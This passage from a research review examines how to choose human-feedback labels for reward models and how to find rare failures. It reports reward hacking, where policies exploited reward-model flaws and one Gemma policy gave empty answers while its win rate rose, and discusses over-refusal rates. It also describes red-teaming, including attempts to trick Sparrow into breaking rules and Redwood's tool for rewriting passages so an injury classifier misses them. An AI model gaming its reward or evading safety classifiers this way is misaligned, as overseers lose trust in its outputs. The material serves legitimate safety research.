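where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and the $z_s$ are the feature differences of the comparisons that people have already labelled. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small positive number $\lambda$ makes sure that $H$ has an inverse. The weight $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$ is 0.25 for an even comparison and 0.045 when one answer leads by three points, so labels on predictable comparisons count for little. In words, a pair is uncertain if its answers differ in a direction in which the labelled comparisons hardly vary.

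In the example with one unusual prompt among 100,000, this rule reaches the unusual prompt very quickly. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that every label has a weight of one. All prompts start with an uncertainty of 1, so the first label almost certainly goes to a common prompt. The uncertainty then falls to 0.71 on common prompts but only to 0.94 on the unusual one, which therefore gets the second label. Random sampling would need about 69,000 labels for an even chance of reaching it. After that, the rule alternates between the two kinds of prompt, so about half of all further labels go to the single unusual prompt. Giving one prompt that many labels is wasteful unless a mistake on it would be very harmful.

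The rule can only find prompts that the network represents differently from common ones. After 1,000 labels on common prompts, the unusual prompt would still have an uncertainty of 0.87. If the network represented it just like a common prompt, its uncertainty would be 0.03, even if people's preferences on the two were exactly opposite. The prompt must also be in the pool.

#### What the guarantee covers

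Das and colleagues prove a limit on the policy's loss of reward on the prompt where it does worst. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the parameters, it is

$$\max_{x}\Big[r^*(x, y^*) - r^*(x, \pi_T(x))\Big] \;\lesssim\; m\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $y^*$ is the best answer to prompt $x$, $\pi_T(x)$ is the policy's answer, and $m$ is the number of features. Halving the limit takes four times as many labels. Because the limit applies to the worst prompt, it covers rare prompts in the pool as well as common ones.

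The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the features and parameters are bounded. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over all leads that the permitted parameters allow. It is about 22 if no lead can exceed three points, and it grows exponentially with the largest possible lead. In the example with the unusual prompt, leads can reach 23 points, so $\kappa$ is about ten billion and the theorem's bound is too loose to be informative for any realistic number of labels. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the algorithm finds the unusual prompt immediately.

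The features of real reward models usually change during training, so the matrix $H$ describes these models only approximately. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, researchers haven't fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

### The experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma

For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the algorithm. It selects comparisons in batches and gives every label the same weight in the matrix, which takes less computation. Because the algorithm calculates uncertainty only once per batch, a batch may contain many near-duplicates. And with equal weights, if the features stay fixed, the selection no longer depends on what people answered, so the algorithm can't concentrate on comparisons that the reward model got wrong.

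The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb website and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Instead of people, a sentiment classifier labelled the comparisons, always preferring the more positive text. From a pool of 5,000 comparisons, active selection with 250 labels gave a more accurate reward model than random selection with 2,000. A policy trained against a reward model with 500 actively selected labels also won 60% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best reward model from random selection, which used 2,000 labels. Active selection therefore needed far fewer labels, but the task has only one simple preference, which applies to every prompt.

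The second experiment used Anthropic's public comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, with Gemma 2B as the language model and a larger reward model as the gold reward. Active selection again produced more accurate reward models at budgets of up to 4,000 labels. When each method had 2,000 labels, the policy from active selection again won 60% of comparisons scored by the gold reward model.

The researchers had built the pool to make selection matter. Comparisons in which the two answers' gold rewards differed by less than one point rose from about 43% of the original data to 56% of the pool. Clear comparisons, with a difference of more than three points, fell from 19% to 12.5%. Das and colleagues say random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a pool, so the advantage over random sampling could be smaller on an ordinary collection.

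### Labels for comparisons whose outcome is in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that Das and colleagues' rule can waste labels on comparisons where the better answer is already clear. Suppose the reward model estimates that one answer leads by 5 points, give or take 3, in one comparison, and by 0.2 points, give or take 1, in another. The rule selects the first comparison for labelling because its margin of error is wider, even though the leading answer there is almost certainly better, while either answer could be better in the second.

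Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm therefore subtracts the size of the estimated lead from the margin of error $D(z)$ and labels the comparison with the largest result:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D(z) - |z \cdot \hat\theta|$$

The first comparison scores −2 and the second scores 0.8, so people label the second. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) likewise conclude that a good set of comparisons covers the network's representations widely and has moderate differences in reward. They also found that comparing answers to different prompts made labels considerably more useful.

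#### A guarantee that depends on the problem

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for the hardest problem that fits its assumptions, so it can't promise that an easier problem will need fewer labels. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm has an instance-dependent guarantee, in which the number of labels depends on the actual problem. The goal is to rank every pair in the pool correctly, and the main term in the number of labels is proportional to

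$$\rho^* = \min_{w}\;\max_{z}\; \frac{z^{\top} H_w^{-1} z}{(z \cdot \theta^*)^2}, \qquad H_w = \sum_z w_z\,\sigma'(z \cdot \theta^*)\, z z^{\top}$$

where $w_z$ is the share of labels that goes to comparison $z$. The numerator measures how uncertain a comparison remains under that division of labels, and the denominator is the square of its true lead. The best division therefore gives more labels to comparisons that are hard to settle.

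Zhao and Jun illustrate the difference with $m$ comparisons, where a label on one gives no information about the others. The true lead is 1 in all but one of them, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. Das and colleagues' rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs a number of labels proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$. The simpler of the two new algorithms needs about $m + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 1,000 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Das and colleagues' rule needs 100,000 labels and the new algorithm needs 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

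The researchers also prove that, for the main term, no method can beat theirs by more than a constant factor. This factor is about 2.8 if no true lead exceeds three points, but about 12,500 if leads reach 11.5 points, as they do in the example with the unusual prompt. For the proof to work, the elaborate algorithm also has people label all its chosen comparisons a second time.

The saving comes from near ties, which aren't necessarily rare. If two answers differ by only 0.1 points, choosing the worse one makes almost no difference, yet it still counts as an error under the guarantee. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all answers correctly, not only find the best one. For rare prompts, however, subtracting the estimated lead may be harmful. If a reward model is overconfident on rare inputs, as Liu expects, a large but mistaken lead makes the comparison less likely to be chosen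 for labelling. In the example with the unusual prompt, the wrong answer leads by 11.5 points, so the remaining uncertainty is positive only if the margin of error exceeds 11.5 points.

#### The measured gains

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on the same Anthropic data, using a frozen version of Gemma 2 with a trainable last layer. They selected comparisons for labelling in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their reward models were consistently more accurate on new comparisons than those from five other methods, including Das and colleagues' rule and random selection. A common statistical method that ignores the labels did well early but then stalled, while always labelling the closest comparison did badly at first and caught up later.

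Each reward model also picked the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured the paper's method over all five alternatives at three budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

On artificial data, the more elaborate algorithm settled a larger share of 100 comparisons than any of the five other methods, both with about 10,000 labels and with 20,000. It took this many labels because 40 of the comparisons had leads of only 0.045 to 0.09 points, at which people choose the better answer 51% or 52% of the time. Always labelling the closest comparison did much worse here than every other method, because its labels went to these near ties instead of the other comparisons.

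### Selection while the policy is training

The experiments so far used comparisons selected from a fixed pool. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers as it learns, and people or other models label them. Gao and colleagues estimated that fresh comparisons would reduce over-optimisation.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that an online method developed at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match a billion. The method combines a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, a search for informative comparisons, continual updates and a small bonus on every training signal, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be credited to the choice of comparisons alone. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online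 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) describes a method that rewards the policy for exploring where past comparisons leave the most uncertainty, and reports consistent improvements over strong alternatives.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion about selection. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, to train four policies with about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, random or active selection chose pairs of answers, and a reward model or a GPT-5 model labelled them. Both selection methods had the same number of labels and training steps.

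Active selection had two stages. It first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's answers are:

$$\text{entropy}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

for $M$ sampled answers $y_i$. From those prompts, it took the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities.

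The table shows some of the results and gives each win rate with its spread across three runs. The win rate is how often the judge that supplied the labels preferred the trained policy's answers to those of its starting version. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random, % | Win rate, active, % | Ability, random | Ability, active |
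|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2, 3B | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3, 1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3, 1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma, 2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama 3.2, 3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
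| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3, 1.7B | 42.6 ± 22.4 | 61.5 ± 7.0 | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, and active selection in the other 10. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds against 9 on one graphics processor. That difference matters less when people do the labelling, since their time may cost more than three minutes of computation.

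Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so training mainly adjusts its style, and a random sample of its own varied answers may provide enough information. Active selection may still help prevent collapse. On harmlessness, some Gemma runs with random selection collapsed, including one where the policy ended up giving only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%. Active selection avoided these collapses, but it wasn't a reliable protection, because runs with either method lost general ability on UltraFeedback when Skywork was the judge.

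The experiment is strong evidence against this method, but weaker evidence against active selection in general. Zhao and Jun prefer comparisons whose outcome is in doubt, whereas this method takes the pairs with the largest estimated difference. Labelling such a pair changes the policy much only if the estimate is wrong, so the method depends on finding confident but wrong estimates. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method, on two datasets, with no policy above 7 billion parameters.

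### People whose preferences change

All these algorithms use earlier labels to choose what to ask next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) question this approach for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They cite a study by Boestler and colleagues in which participants judged some pairs of patients repeatedly. For certain pairs, about 10–18% of the answers differed from the participant's usual choice. From one day to the next, many participants also changed how much weight they gave to features such as a patient's number of dependents.

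Keswani and colleagues simulated people answering up to 50 comparisons, chosen either at random or by one of two active selection methods. The first picks the comparison closest to a tie. The second, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible sets of preferences and picks the comparison whose answer should best distinguish between them.

Both active methods did better than asking random questions until the simulated person's preferences changed. When each option had five features, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. The outdated answers had influenced the choice of later questions, which doesn't happen when questions are random.

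The advantage also shrank when the simulated people used rules or information that the learning model lacked. This matters for rare prompts, because the right answer may depend on a distinction that the reward model doesn't represent. The questions that the model scores as most informative may then fail to test that distinction.

The Bayesian method still beat choosing questions at random when the noise came from people making more mistakes on close comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But active selection had little or no advantage in most cases when the weights behind people's choices varied from one question to the next. Labelers with different values might affect a reward model similarly, although the simulations followed one person at a time. The statistical review of human feedback describes methods that also choose whom to ask, which could help when only a few labelers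 understand an unusual subject.

### Uncertain, ambiguous and rare prompts

Das and colleagues, Zhao and Jun, and Oh and colleagues all report averages over ordinary test prompts. None of them measured performance on rare prompts separately or counted how many of the selected prompts were rare. Their results therefore don't show whether selection fixes rare cases, and their disagreement about averages may not apply to those cases.

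Like a reward model's average accuracy, the overall win rate changes little when only rare prompts improve. Even a 30-point gain on the rarest 1% of prompts would raise it by only 0.3 points. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the win rate usually varied by more than one point between runs of the same method, which would have hidden an improvement of this size. Selection could also raise the average by settling near ties among common prompts, without improving rare ones.

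How often selection picks rare prompts depends on the measure it uses. Entropy is high when a prompt allows many different answers, as a request for a poem does. Such requests are common, as InstructGPT's comparison prompts showed. The formula adds up the unpredictability of every token, so it also favours prompts with long answers. But a rare prompt, such as a question about an obscure law, may have low entropy if the policy always gives the same wrong answer.

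Choosing the comparisons closest to a tie has a similar weakness. If people are evenly divided between two answers, the estimated lead stays near zero however many labels they give, so a rule that always picks the closest comparison will keep choosing that one. Das and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable, because uncertainty about a comparison falls with each label even when people disagree. But the measure depends on the network representing the rare prompt differently from common ones.

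Many methods also choose only which answers to compare, not which prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, estimates the quality of candidate answers and uses the estimates to decide which pairs to label. This can help with rarely produced answers, but it can't add a kind of prompt missing from the collection.

An alternative is to select by rarity. *Can I see an Example?* (2022), a study of image recognition, criticises standard active selection for assuming that all categories are equally common and for judging success by overall accuracy. In its method, a person supplies an example of a named rare category instead of labelling an image that the algorithm has found. This needs no large pool of unlabelled images, but somebody has to list the rare categories first.

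### Prompts for training the policy

Developers also choose the prompts on which a policy trains against the reward model. This requires no new human comparisons, but it raises the same question of whether a wider range of prompts helps. At ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an original one million and found no improvement (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then fell.

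Their generative reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equal quality. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, even though the references were correct solutions or the best of several sampled answers. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

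The selection method Pre-PPO keeps only the tenth of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Adding these prompts to the original million raised the overall test score of a policy with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on mathematics and code before other subjects brought it to 35.4. In a separate human evaluation, the two changes together raised the score from 64.4 to 67.6.

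Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. The selection rule takes the lowest-scoring prompts first, so the extra prompts had higher scores. The result therefore shows that adding less suitable prompts can hurt, but not that variety does. Putting back the excluded mathematics and logic prompts helped slightly, which suggests that the harm came mainly from creative writing and role play, where the reward model had no correct solution to check against. The researchers compared Pre-PPO with the original prompts and with the full collection, but comparing it with a random tenth of the new prompts would have tested the selection rule better.

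In these tests, the category closest to rare prompts was a set of tasks unlike the training data. Pre-PPO raised the larger policy's score on that set from 35.0 to 37.9. With both changes, a policy with about 25 billion parameters gained only 0.4 points on it. Unfamiliar tasks aren't necessarily rare in use, so this is indirect evidence at best.

Pre-PPO keeps the policy away from many prompts on which the reward model fails, but it doesn't fix the reward model. The discarded prompts would be good candidates for human labels, since the reward model rates bad answers to many of them highly. Choosing pairs with nearly equal scores could easily miss these errors, because the reward model often scored the worse answer much higher. People at ByteDance found them by reading the answers.

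## Asking people to find and judge rare failures

Reading answers is a practical way to find failures when they are common, as they were among ByteDance's highest-scoring answers. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, a person could read for months before finding one. People can also provoke failures by writing prompts they expect a model to handle badly. Labels on those failures can then be used to train the model. How much time this saves depends on how long it would take to find the same failures by reading answers at random.

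### How many answers people would have to read

Suppose that people read $n$ randomly chosen answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, people have to read about 300,000 answers without finding a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. At 30 seconds an answer, that takes 2,500 hours. This figure holds only if the answers respond to the kinds of prompt users send and readers recognise every failure. If readers recognise only half of the failures, they have to read about 600,000 answers.

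Showing that a repair worked takes even more reading. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers from each version of the model. If the repair halves a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 4.7 million answers from each version.

A test needs far fewer answers once people know which prompts cause the failure. Suppose only one prompt in 50,000 causes it, and the model fails on half of its answers to those prompts. The overall rate is again 1 in 100,000, but a test that uses only the relevant prompts needs about 55 answers from each version to detect the same halving. Finding the right prompts makes a repair much easier to measure as well as to train. However, the small test covers only the prompts that people thought of, and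 users may cause the same failure in other ways.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate how often a failure will occur in heavy use without sampling that many answers. An ordinary test records whether each answer shows the failure. Their method instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the failure, which is informative even when it is far too small to show up in a single answer.

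Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) = K\,n^{-s}$$

so the logarithm of the left-hand side forms a straight line when plotted against $\log n$. The researchers fit the constants $K$ and $s$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which predicts this pattern for some distributions but not all.

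Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
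| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Such forecasts are sensitive to a few measurements. If the second measured value were about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be nearly six times lower.

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each one, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly calculated a model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling answers.

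The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the prompts' scores instead of only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

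The researchers also forecast the share of prompts that would have more than a set chance of eliciting a telltale word, in cases where the small test had contained almost no such prompts. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of at least 2,000. This share is closer to what a developer wants to know about a rare failure, because it estimates how many prompts reliably cause it.

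In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched the answers for keywords. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would elicit the behaviour in more than half of its answers were right 75% of the time. People couldn't realistically judge a million answers, so this test depends on an automatic check that recognises the failure.

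The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, because checking forecasts for billions of prompts would have cost too much. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast. Real users may change their requests after seeing how a model responds, and Jones and colleagues didn't test how well the method works when they do. Someone also has to define the failure in advance, so a developer can use a forecast to judge whether a known failure deserves human labels, but not to find unknown ones.

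### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

The best-known early evidence that human feedback can help more than scale is that labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, give or take three points. When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, the figure was still 71%. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

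The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training, so the improvement extends to new users. But these results are averages, and if InstructGPT had lost every comparison on the rarest 1% of prompts, its win rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

Another comparison in the paper gives some reason to expect feedback to help less with unfamiliar requests. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering. Against a baseline that had learned from people's example answers, these two models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons, while InstructGPT won 73%. The collections contained many tasks, but the tasks didn't resemble what customers asked for. The training methods also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

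### Trying to make Sparrow break its rules

InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged ordinary requests, but in the same year DeepMind asked people to try to cause failures. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the internet for evidence. Participants chose the best of several answers, and their choices trained a reward model. Participants also talked to Sparrow and tried to trick it into breaking specific rules, such as a ban on threats or on claiming to be a person. These conversations trained a separate rule model to detect breaches, and DeepMind then used both models to train Sparrow.

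Judging each rule separately makes labels more informative. If one answer is more helpful than another but contains dangerous advice, an ordinary comparison yields only a single preference, and the reward model has to infer from many such labels how much helpfulness and safety each count. Asking the labeler whether an answer breaks a specific rule removes that ambiguity. Asking people to provoke violations also produces examples that are rare in ordinary conversation.

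Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time after its training. DeepMind reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often under similar attacks, or about 24% of the time. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary of the research, gives 20% for the original model. By either figure, the rate fell by more than half.

It is less clear how much of the reduction came from the rule model. The original model had a written description of how to behave but none of Sparrow's training on human feedback, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the ordinary preference labels and the targeted ones. Isolating the rule model's effect would require a version of Sparrow trained on preferences alone. The 8% also describes conversations in which people were trying to cause a breach. Breaches could be far rarer in ordinary use,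 and the result doesn't show how much the training reduced them there.

Participants kept attacking Sparrow as it trained, and DeepMind continually added their conversations to the data. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of fresh labelling to reduce over-optimisation.

Training Sparrow to follow the rules didn't make its answers less well supported by evidence. Participants judged 78% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by the evidence it cited, compared with the 61% given in the summary for the original model.

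One unwanted behaviour, reinforcing gender stereotypes, became slightly worse, even though the rules told Sparrow not to use stereotypes. On a test scored from −1 (always challenges stereotypes) to 1 (always reinforces them), the original model scored 0.06 and Sparrow scored 0.10. A person who reads one conversation can't tell whether a model assumes that nurses are women more often than it should. Some failures are visible only across many answers, so asking people to provoke individual breaches is a poor way to find them.

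### Searching for injuries that a filter missed

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose a narrower task and aimed for a much lower failure rate. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a system to read three sentences of a story and write the next one without injuring any character. A language model proposes continuations, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the chance that each one introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a cut-off, the system rejects the continuation and tries again. The classifier works much like a reward model in best-of-n selection, because its scores decide which continuation the reader sees.

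A failure is an injury that the classifier passes as safe. After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, the researchers collected harder ones in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand, looking for injuries to which the classifier gave a probability below 5%. This produced 1,492 training passages.
2. GPT-3 reworded those passages, and people labelled 12,514 versions that the classifier had accepted.
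3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier and suggested substitutes that would lower its estimate. This added 4,904 passages.

The researchers removed one ordinary passage for every new one they added, so all their classifiers trained on the same number of labels. This makes the experiment one of the few direct tests of whether targeted labels help more than the same number of ordinary ones. In the last version, about 11% of the labels came from the search for failures.

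| | Ordinary labels only | With all three kinds of targeted label |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Targeted labels roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. A contractor with the tool could still find around 18 failures in an eight-hour day. Passages that fooled the last classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that the new labels hadn't fixed.

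The random sample shows no improvement, but it was too small to rule out a large one. People labelled 100,033 new passages and found injuries in 2,447, of which each classifier missed two or three. Two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. By the formula for comparing two rates, an evaluator would need about 58,000 injurious passages per classifier to detect a halving of the miss rate, if each classifier had its own random sample. Only about one passage in 40 contained an injury, so people would have to label more than two million passages per classifier.

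The same random sample yielded about one failure per 50,000 passages, and at least two people read each passage. If each reading took ten seconds, finding one failure this way took nearly 280 hours of work, over 1,000 times as long as with the rewriting tool. The two kinds of failure aren't equivalent, though, because the story-writing model produced the random ones, while the contractors could write passages that it might never produce.

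#### Redwood's correction

dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, concluded that the organisation's first blog post about the project had been too positive. The username belongs to Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author. The project aimed to build a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell. The final system still produced such text in random samples, and the targeted labels hadn't made it less frequent.

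Severe failures also remained. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the system's cut-off of about 0.2%. Most of the contractors' passages had been much less clear, often only implying an injury. The contractors were trying to get the lowest possible score for a passage that still counted as injurious, so they worked at the border of the definition. Because few of the targeted examples were blatant, dmz wasn't surprised that blatant failures persisted.

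The doubled search time may also overstate the improvement. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors worked with the final tool. dmz suspects that the classifier partly learned to flag passages with signs of these tricks, without getting much better at detecting injuries elsewhere. Smaller batches with an update after each would have forced contractors to look for new tricks.

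A follow-up analysis suggested that the classifier was too small. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out passages from the rewriting tool as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious. It had learned to give these passages somewhat higher estimates, which helped at the system's strict cut-off, but it hadn't learned to identify the injuries. dmz thought the models weren't capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 such examples. Training the same small model on more targeted labels might therefore have achieved little.

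Using a larger model didn't clearly solve the problem either. In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, which is several hundred times larger, failed to recognise the exploding eyes as an injury when he asked directly. It became much more reliable when he prompted it to go through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the passage exploited weaknesses of a different classifier, and that a fair test would use the same tool to attack GPT-3 itself. This is only one passage, but it suggests that reasoning can matter as much as size on rare cases.

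dmz doesn't regard the project as proof that targeted labels fail, because choices in the training process could explain the weak results. The project does show that search time, the measure on which the labels looked best, can improve without a detectable change in ordinary use.

Sparrow and the injury filter both date from 2022. A more capable model might learn more from the same labels, as dmz expects of larger classifiers, or it might have fewer failures that people can find.

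### Side effects of targeted labels

The injury filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages because its cut-off was strict. In the random sample, it rejected about ten harmless passages for every injury it caught. Training on labelled failures may also make a model too cautious, but the targeted labels didn't cause these rejections, since the classifier trained without them rejected slightly more. The rejections did little damage because the system could try another continuation, and people rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones.

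Over-refusal does more harm in a chatbot, where the user may have only one acceptable request to make. It is also hard to avoid when the failure is rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse about 1,000 of them for each dangerous one it stops. Pairing each failure with a similar but harmless request should help, because a reward model can then learn to tell them apart. The injury data included many harmless passages from the same search, which may be why false alarms didn't increase.

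#### Losses on common prompts

Training on human feedback can also damage abilities that the feedback doesn't cover. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on the original training text, and labelers liked the answers just as much. Developers could use the same remedy when targeted labels cause losses, although targeted labels didn't cause these. In the injury experiment, replacing 11% of the ordinary labels didn't measurably worsen results on ordinary passages.

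A larger share can be harmful if the model can't distinguish the rare prompts from the common ones. Take the earlier example of a reward model that sees only which answer is longer, where people prefer the longer one 70% of the time on common prompts and 10% of the time on rare ones. If rare prompts make up a share $s$ of the comparisons, the model predicts that people will choose the longer answer with probability

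$$0.7\,(1 - s) + 0.1\,s = 0.7 - 0.6\,s$$

When targeted labels make up 10% of all labels, the model predicts a 64% chance that people will prefer the longer answer. This is less accurate for common prompts, but the model still ranks their answers as most people would. When the share rises above one-third, the prediction falls below 50% and the model starts to prefer shorter answers everywhere, so its accuracy on common prompts drops from 70% to 30%. A developer who adds many targeted labels therefore needs to test the model on common prompts too.

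The damage can affect other rare inputs. Ouyang and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which efforts to make language models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because misleading correlations in the training data linked such text with toxicity.

#### Disagreement about unusual cases

People who search for failures tend to collect cases on which labelers disagree. Contractors in the injury project could submit a passage only if they believed it contained an injury. Yet in the training data, only 46% of the handwritten passages and 62% of those made with the tool were labeled as containing one. Some of the failures that searchers seem to find may therefore be passages that other people wouldn't count as failures.

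Simple labelling errors have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier labels 50,000 passages as safe, one of them contains an injury, and people mistakenly see an injury in 1% of harmless passages. One reader per passage then reports about 500 failures, of which at most one is real. If two readers must agree and their errors are independent, the number of false reports drops to about five, and with three readers it drops to about 0.05. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an ambiguous passage may mislead all three readers for the same reason.

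For the random sample, Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each passage and a third settle disagreements. During training, they counted a passage as injurious if labelers were unsure. This makes sense when missing an injury is much worse than raising a false alarm, but it resolves every doubtful case the same way. On questions of taste or politics, a developer may have no reason to favour one side, and more labels would only show that people disagree.

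#### Failures that nobody looks for

Sparrow's participants tested it against 23 rules, so a harmful answer that broke none of them would not have been labelled as a violation. The injury project targeted a single kind of failure instead of a long list of rules, but its contractors still covered only part of it. Researchers using the same tool found more severe failures because they had different search strategies.

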